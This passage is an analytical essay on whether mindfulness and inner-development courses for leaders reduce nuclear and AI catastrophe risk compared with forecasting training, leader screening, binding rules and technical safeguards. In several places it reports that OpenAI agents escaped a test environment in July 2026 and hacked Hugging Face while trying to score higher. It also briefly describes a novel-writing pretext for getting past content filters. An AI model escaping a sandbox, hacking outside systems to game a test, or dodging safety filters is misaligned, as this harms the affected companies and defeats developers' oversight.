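Altman is an unusually relevant case because he meditated for years and has described in detail what it did for him. He gave this account in *Leading with Crippling Anxiety, Discovering Meditation, and Building Intelligence with Self-Awareness*, a January 2022 episode of The Art of Accomplishment, a podcast whose hosts sell self-development courses.

He said that he was very anxious when he began his career and came to work most days in a panic, convinced that the company needed new priorities. During one difficult negotiation, he lay on the floor of a hot studio house and struggled to breathe. He dismissed meditation for years before trying it in the hope of becoming more productive and less unhappy. Sitting for an hour with his eyes closed, without trying to do anything, helped most. He became calmer, cared less about what other people thought of him,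 and believed that he made better decisions. By the time of the interview he meditated much less, though he said he could still observe himself with detachment.

Advocates hope to hear this sort of thing from a powerful executive. But Altman also said that meditation made him more productive and that he cared more about his work because of it. Ten months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which began the current AI boom. His account fits the earlier experiments in which mindfulness seemed to make people steadier in pursuing what they already cared about.

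By 2026 Altman was calling for limits on how intelligent AI should become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him calling this "not a natural position" for him. An event seems to have influenced him more than any practice did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei cites the same incident and the speed of recent progress to explain his own change of mind. Khrushchev's greater caution in 1962 also followed a fright and new information.

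Altman's case shows that someone can meditate seriously for years and then help to lead a dangerous race. This refutes the claim that inner change is sufficient, at least if the change he describes counts as inner change. But one case can't show that meditation had no effect on his decisions. Without it, he might have raced harder or dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a technical problem, or he might have become frightened sooner. We can't observe what he would have done without meditating, and the only account of what meditation changed is his own.

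### Critics of mindfulness in politics and business

Some critics think that mindfulness fails to overcome bad incentives and even helps to keep them in place. Rachel Lilley, a researcher at Aberystwyth University, summarises the case made by the management scholar Ronald Purser, who calls the commercial version "McMindfulness", in openDemocracy's *Does mindfulness in politics make any difference?*. Purser accepts that mindfulness may help people to manage stress, but argues that its enthusiasts ignore the political and economic systems that cause it. Lilley adds that calmer politicians still work in badly designed institutions with too few resources, which encourage short-sighted decisions. She fears that bringing therapeutic practices into such institutions could help to sustain them.

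An essay in the newsletter Good Leadership criticises the Inner Development Goals for treating virtues such as humility as skills that people can acquire without asking what is just. On this view, inner development is a "shock absorber" for a failing system and a "moral placebo", because people feel they have done something about a problem while its causes remain.

Critics say these courses treat symptoms, and this is largely true of mindfulness in Parliament. A course can make an MP less stressed, but it doesn't shorten a 70-hour week. That isn't a reason to refuse it, since people take painkillers while they wait for an operation. The critics need to show that relieving stress makes reform less likely, and neither Lilley nor the newsletter provides evidence that it does. British politicians who had trained later campaigned for changes in public policy, mostly for wider use of mindfulness.

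The critics also worry that courses lend legitimacy to organisations that don't deserve it. A company could advertise its executives' retreats instead of cutting its emissions. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what similar companies with and without such a programme did about emissions.

The most serious objection to inner training as a way to lower catastrophic risk is that it calms justified alarm. In his 2022 interview, Altman said that some of the communities most involved in AI safety were "the least calm", and that it would be quite bad if those people built AI. He thought surviving the arrival of advanced AI would require something like caution without fear. Panic can lead to bad choices, as it did early in his own career. But in September 2026 Pachocki, his chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring AI well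 enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The anxious people in 2022 may have been responding sensibly to what they knew.

The experiments in which meditation reduced people's guilt, and with it their willingness to make amends, give this charge some support. If meditation can ease guilt that someone ought to feel, it could presumably ease warranted fear too. But the experiments used brief exercises, and Altman's calm didn't stop him from raising the alarm in 2026. He had also told his interviewers that fear is often an important signal. A good course would teach leaders to ask whether their fear is justified before trying to reduce it.

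Lilley's alternative is to combine mindfulness with behavioural science. She and her colleagues taught this to teams of directors in the Welsh Government, including some responsible for climate change and finance. The directors examined how bias and emotion affected their work, which sounds more relevant to policy than following the breath. Surveys before and after the programme found that participants became less stressed than people who had taken standard mindfulness courses, and some said that they listened better and challenged themselves more. But Lilley helped to develop the programme, and she gives no figures and doesn't say whether participants were randomly assigned. The programme also doesn't answer the structural objection, because a director who understands her own biases still has the same budget and ministers.

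### Changing the rules

Leaders write the rules that set everyone's incentives, which gives advocates of inner development a good reply to the structural objection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 for racing would make holding back the best choice for both companies, even if neither leader cared about the other. A wise legislator who introduced that fine could therefore do more than many wise executives who only tried to resist temptation.

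Some company heads do seem to want such rules, but their motives are hard to judge. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation shapes incentives, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doesn't think the industry should police itself. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A leader's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would cost her company more than its rivals.

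The people who could impose the rules have mostly declined. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Governments are therefore in much the same position as the companies. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but on 2 December VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

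Rivals have sometimes agreed on rules for themselves. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had badly frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both wanted an agreement. The treaty supports the view that leaders can change the incentives they face, since the two men's decisions changed what each country could expect of the other. But both of them had to want it, and it covered only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the countries couldn't agree on inspections.

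Training might make such agreements a little more likely if it reached the few people who negotiate them. American voters now seem to be doing more to change the incentives. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI have made Congress more likely to pass a safety law.

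## Comparison with institutional and technical approaches

Inner development courses are meant to change leaders themselves, while safety laws change what leaders gain or lose by taking risks. Governments and companies can also teach leaders to judge evidence, keep dangerous people out of powerful jobs, or build equipment that limits what anyone in those jobs can do.

Two decisions provide a fair test of all five levers: whether a president launches nuclear weapons on a warning that may be false, and whether an AI company goes ahead with a model that may be dangerous. The criteria for each lever are how good the evidence is, whether the benefit lasts after a change of leader, how much the lever depends on goodwill, what it costs and how it fails.

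### Teaching people to judge evidence

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a forecasting course in four tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers chose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and gave probabilities for the possible answers. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to take the course, which lasted less than an hour, and the rest to no training. Among other things, the course taught people to start with how often similar past cases had turned out a given way, to revise their forecasts as evidence arrived, and to watch for common biases.

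The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives the right answer a probability *q* scores 2(1 − *q*)², so 0 is the best possible score and 2 is the worst. Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the second year, they averaged 0.34 against 0.39, which is equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 59% instead of 56%. The gap is small, but forecasters don't differ much from one another, so the yearly gains amount to roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The scores depended on what actually happened, so a wish to please the teacher could not have raised them.

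The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. Part of their advantage may have come from working harder on each question, since in the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question and the untrained made 1.9. A president who has ten minutes to decide can't revise an estimate for months. The comparison included only people who attempted more than 30 questions, so it could be biased if the training affected who gave up. The participants were also well-educated volunteers who lost nothing by being wrong.

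In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, though this may be partly because questions with obvious precedents are easier. Forecasts that relied on thinking about powerful politicians and their preferences had no such advantage.

A president who receives a warning of an attack needs a comparison class to judge it. Suppose an early-warning system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never misses a real attack, and an attack comes on one night in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. But if relations are so bad that an attack comes on one night in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 50% chance of being real. A president can't work out which of these situations she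 is in just by being calm.

The usual doubt about such training, raised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that people forget it once nothing reminds them to look for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this with 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes, with feedback on how often they had shown confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In one of their ordinary classes, with no mention of the game, they also decided whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case copies the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Students had to compare two separate graphs to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

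Racing was the wrong choice, and 58.8% of the students who had already played the training game made it, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. That is a difference of 13 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 25. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* put the reduction at 29%, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which fits these percentages.

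Students had picked their own training dates, so those who trained before the case may have differed from those who trained after it. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days before or after the case, and found an even larger gap (48.0% against 72.7%). This is reassuring, but the comparison included only 94 people. The effect had not clearly faded in students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, though there were only 57 such students.

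This was a field experiment only in a loose sense, since it used a classroom exercise in which nobody could lose money or lives. Still, it measured a choice between a safe and a dangerous option, and participants didn't know that anyone was testing their training. No mindfulness trial of leaders has measured anything so close to the third link of the chain. The study of American judges who took an economics course also suggests that teaching can change official decisions.

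Judgement training shares several weaknesses with inner training. A leader has to agree to take it, and the office loses her skill when she leaves. It also does not improve her aims, and accurate forecasts may make a ruthless leader more dangerous. But it is cheap enough to give to every adviser and duty officer as well, and some of them will stay on under the next leader.

*Debiasing Decisions*, by the researchers behind the detective game, lists two ways to reduce bias besides training: changing people's incentives and changing how choices are presented to them. A warning centre could, for example, print the system's record of false alarms at the top of every alert. The president would then see the comparison class even if she had never taken a course.

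### Choosing different leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes keeping malevolent people out of power. It defines them as people who are very high in at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Its examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent leader to act more recklessly in a crisis, make more threats, and ignore warning signs in a project to build advanced AI.

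The evidence linking leaders' character to the harm they do is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. One relevant study, Gallagher and Allen (2014), found that American presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force.

They note in a footnote that there is no established treatment for malevolence, which is their most difficult point for inner development. If that is right, the leaders who would do the most damage would benefit least from a compassion course, even if they enrolled. Of the three people-centred levers, only selection addresses the risk from such leaders.

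But somebody has to recognise dangerous candidates first. A clever candidate can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire, and charm or bribe former colleagues. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have good self-control and therefore never get a diagnosis or a criminal record. They hope for a test that nobody can fake, perhaps using brain imaging. No such test exists, and they worry that a government could use one to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

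Even a good test for malevolence would make many mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test correctly classifies 90% of both groups. It would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag 99 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not be malevolent. A party might accept a positive result as a reason for a closer background check, but it would be a terrible reason to bar someone from an election.

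The American armed forces already use a cruder kind of screening. They check the mental and physical fitness of people who handle nuclear weapons and remove those who seem unreliable. Nobody does the same for the president. That screening is left to voters, and Althaus and Baumann fear that some voters like ruthlessness in a leader. They also think that many of the best political remedies, such as democracy and the separation of powers, are already familiar. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer promising openings there than in its top priorities (*Risks from malevolent actors*).

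### Sharing the decision to launch

Rules can limit the damage a leader does without anyone having to judge her character. The simplest rule for nuclear weapons would require a second person's consent. In the earlier example, a course cut the chance that a president would launch from 50% to 30%. If she takes no course but needs the consent of a second official who independently refuses half the time, the chance falls to 25%. If the official owes his job to her and refuses only one time in five, the chance falls only to 40%, a smaller reduction than the course achieved.

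Requiring a second official to approve a nuclear launch helps only as far as that official thinks independently. The great advantage of this rule is that it would apply to every later president, including those who would never take a course in inner development. Its main drawback is that an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off the second official. Members of Congress have therefore proposed limits on first use only, in bills introduced since 2016 that would require a declaration of war before a first strike. None has come close to passing. Such limits might also do little about a false warning, because a president who believes the warning thinks the other side has already fired.

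Informal checks are weaker still. In 1974, when Richard Nixon was close to resigning, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the president. That may have been wise, but his authority to do it was doubtful, and the safeguard depended on one official's willingness to act.

### A pledge, an accord and a law

AI developers now work under commitments that vary widely in strength. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the original promise and when it abandoned it.

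This isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. If Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure anyway, the new wording is more honest. The company also later delayed training a model even though it hadn't pledged to. In June, according to Axios, it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

The White House accord, signed by six companies, is broader but also voluntary. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was then considering whether to give the accord legal force.

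Officials and companies have since set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. These deadlines make it easier to see who has kept their word, but a company that misses one breaks no law.

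Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making it the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors must know about the safety of advanced models and have no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that a summary and a redacted version of each report must be public.

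| | Anthropic's pledge | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Pause if safety measures fall behind | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly outside audit |
| Who can end it | The company | Any signatory, for itself | The state legislature; Congress or the courts could override it |
| Legal penalty | None when Anthropic made it | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
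| Position in early December 2026 | Dropped in February | First deadlines on 31 December | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The law binds companies regardless of what their leaders feel, but only weakly. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first fine of $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, would not outweigh the gain from racing. The published reports may matter more, because employees, investors and voters can read them.

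DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether a developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. Since the company writes its own framework, it could probably remove a promise, as Anthropic did, and still pass. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, worries that untested audits will become a "security blanket". State representative Daniel Didech replies that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own plans. Both are probably right, because a weak audit can give false comfort, but without an audit the public has only the company's word.

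### Locks, switches and tests

Technical safeguards go further than rules because they can make a dangerous act physically difficult. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. A thief, a mutinous officer or an ally's soldier can't arm such a weapon without the code, whatever their temperament or character.

The best evidence for technical safeguards comes from accidents. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Other experts dispute how close it came to exploding, but nobody's state of mind could have prevented an explosion once the bomb was falling.

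Locks on nuclear weapons do not stop a president who gives a lawful order, since the system exists to carry that order out. People can also bypass the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force long kept the launch code of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that entering it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

For AI, the nearest equivalents are much less mature. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project describes three in the CBS News article: filters that block dangerous answers, leaving harmful information out of a model's training, and giving unrestricted versions only to trusted partners. A user may get round a filter by, for example, pretending to write a novel about someone who builds a bomb. All three mainly protect against people who misuse a model, and are less effective against a model that acts in ways its developers never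 intended.

Alignment research tries to solve that second problem by making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers also test models before release, but testing has its own dangers. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were trying to score higher on their test, Axios reports, and they hacked at least one company besides Hugging Face. A test environment may therefore have to withstand attempts by the system inside it to break out.

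If alignment research succeeds, its results will remain useful after a chief executive leaves, and other companies can use them. But a company's leaders, or whoever can overrule them, still have to decide whether to fund the research and whether to act on a bad test result.

### The five levers compared

| Lever | Evidence | If the leader changes | Goodwill needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
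| Inner training | Fair for stress, weak for choices | Benefit goes too | The leader must attend and practise | Low, but recurring | A calmer leader decides as before |
| Judgement training | Good for forecasts, some for choices, none for leaders in a crisis | Benefit goes, unless advisers have it too | The leader must attend and want the truth | Very low | Bad aims, or no time to think |
| Selection | Weak; no test that resists faking | Someone must repeat it | Little from the leader, much from those who choose | Low for background checks, high for new tests | Mistakes, or abuse against opponents |
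| Rules and checks | Historical cases, few measurements | Usually survives | Needed to adopt, enforce and keep them | Low in money, high in political effort | Loopholes, obedient checkers, repeal |
| Technical safeguards | Good for nuclear locks and switches, uncertain for advanced AI | Survives if people maintain it | Needed to install it and not bypass it | Moderate to very high | Unforeseen faults; no limit on lawful orders |

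Better sensors and a rule requiring a second person to independently approve a launch seem to protect against a false nuclear warning better than any training for leaders, though a president may have to respond to one before either safeguard exists. No approach yet offers strong protection against a dangerous AI model, because the technical tools are immature and the binding rules are weak.

### An illustrative estimate

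A rough calculation shows what an advocate of inner training would have to establish. The yearly reduction in risk from training a leader is

*R* × *s* × *t* × *p* × *e*

where *R* is the yearly risk of the catastrophe, *s* the share of it that passes through the leader's discretion, *t* the chance that the leader has taken the course, *p* the chance that the effect persists until the decision, and *e* the proportion of bad choices that the effect prevents.

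| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.001 | Expert guesswork, with estimates far apart |
| *s* | 0.2 | Cases such as Cuba in 1962; no measurement |
| *t* | 0.3 | Some attendance figures for parliaments, almost none for heads of government |
| *p* | 0.5 | Follow-ups of a few months, mostly on people who aren't leaders |
| *e* | 0.05 | None for real decisions about catastrophes |

The product is 0.0000015, or 1.5 in a million each year. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten worldwide, that would average about 1,200 lives a year.

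Suppose the same effort goes into campaigning for a rule, such as requiring a second signature. The rule has a 5% chance of adoption and, if adopted, prevents 30% of the bad choices in the same share of the risk. The yearly reduction is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 3 in a million, twice as much as the course. If *e* is 0.2 instead of 0.05, however, the course reduces the risk by 6 in a million, twice as much as the rule.

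Both calculations begin with *R* × *s*, so those two numbers cancel out of the comparison, and people who disagree widely about the chance of nuclear war can still agree about which approach is better. The course is better whenever *t* × *p* × *e* is more than 0.05 × 0.3. With these values, that means whenever *e* is above 0.1, so the ranking depends on *e*, the input with the least evidence behind it.

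The inputs for the rule are hardly better, and no study supports the 30%. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. A rule that constrained a president or a powerful industry would presumably have worse odds than the average bill, so 5% isn't absurd.

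Judgement training does fairly well by the same method. If *e* were 0.19, as in the racing exercise, the course would give nearly 6 in a million. Halving that, because the measured effect may be exaggerated and may be weaker in a crisis than in a classroom, gives just under 3, about the same as the rule. Mindfulness has no comparable result, and larger trials have found that it has little effect on choices. Its *e* could be negative if calm made a leader more willing to carry out a strike.

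The yearly figures also leave out how long each approach's effect lasts. At the lower value of *e*, a course reduces risk by a total of 6 in a million if the trained leader stays in office for four years. A rule that lasted 20 years would reduce it by 60 in a million. Cost could change the ranking again, since a political campaign may cost far more than twice as much as a course. The estimate is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but its results are not reliable enough to quote as forecasts.

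### Why rules still need leaders

Leaders adopt rules and can repeal them, so treating rules and training as rivals is incomplete. In early 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it unanimously. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. That letter may have outweighed the committee's unanimous support. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill.

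Illinois's law is also at risk, and its audits might be blocked before the first one takes place. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), but her office had not released the full new text by the end of that month. Separately, President Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

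Advocates of inner development could therefore argue that the best use of a course is to help rules pass. In the estimate above, a course that raised the rule's chance of adoption from 5% to 10% would lower the risk by another 3 in a million, twice the course's direct effect. This is reasonable, but there is no evidence that any course has helped pass a rule about catastrophic risk.

Rules can also make good judgement more useful. If a procedure required a second sensor to confirm a warning before anyone asked the president to decide, she would have time to think and could use whatever calm or knowledge she had. An outside audit might give a worried executive findings to show her board.

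However, the two approaches depend on goodwill at different times. A course depends on the leader wanting to do the right thing, and remembering how, on the day of an emergency. A rule depends on having enough support when it is first put to a vote and whenever someone tries to repeal it. Legislators can schedule the first vote for a calm week, whereas a leader may have to respond to a false warning at any time.
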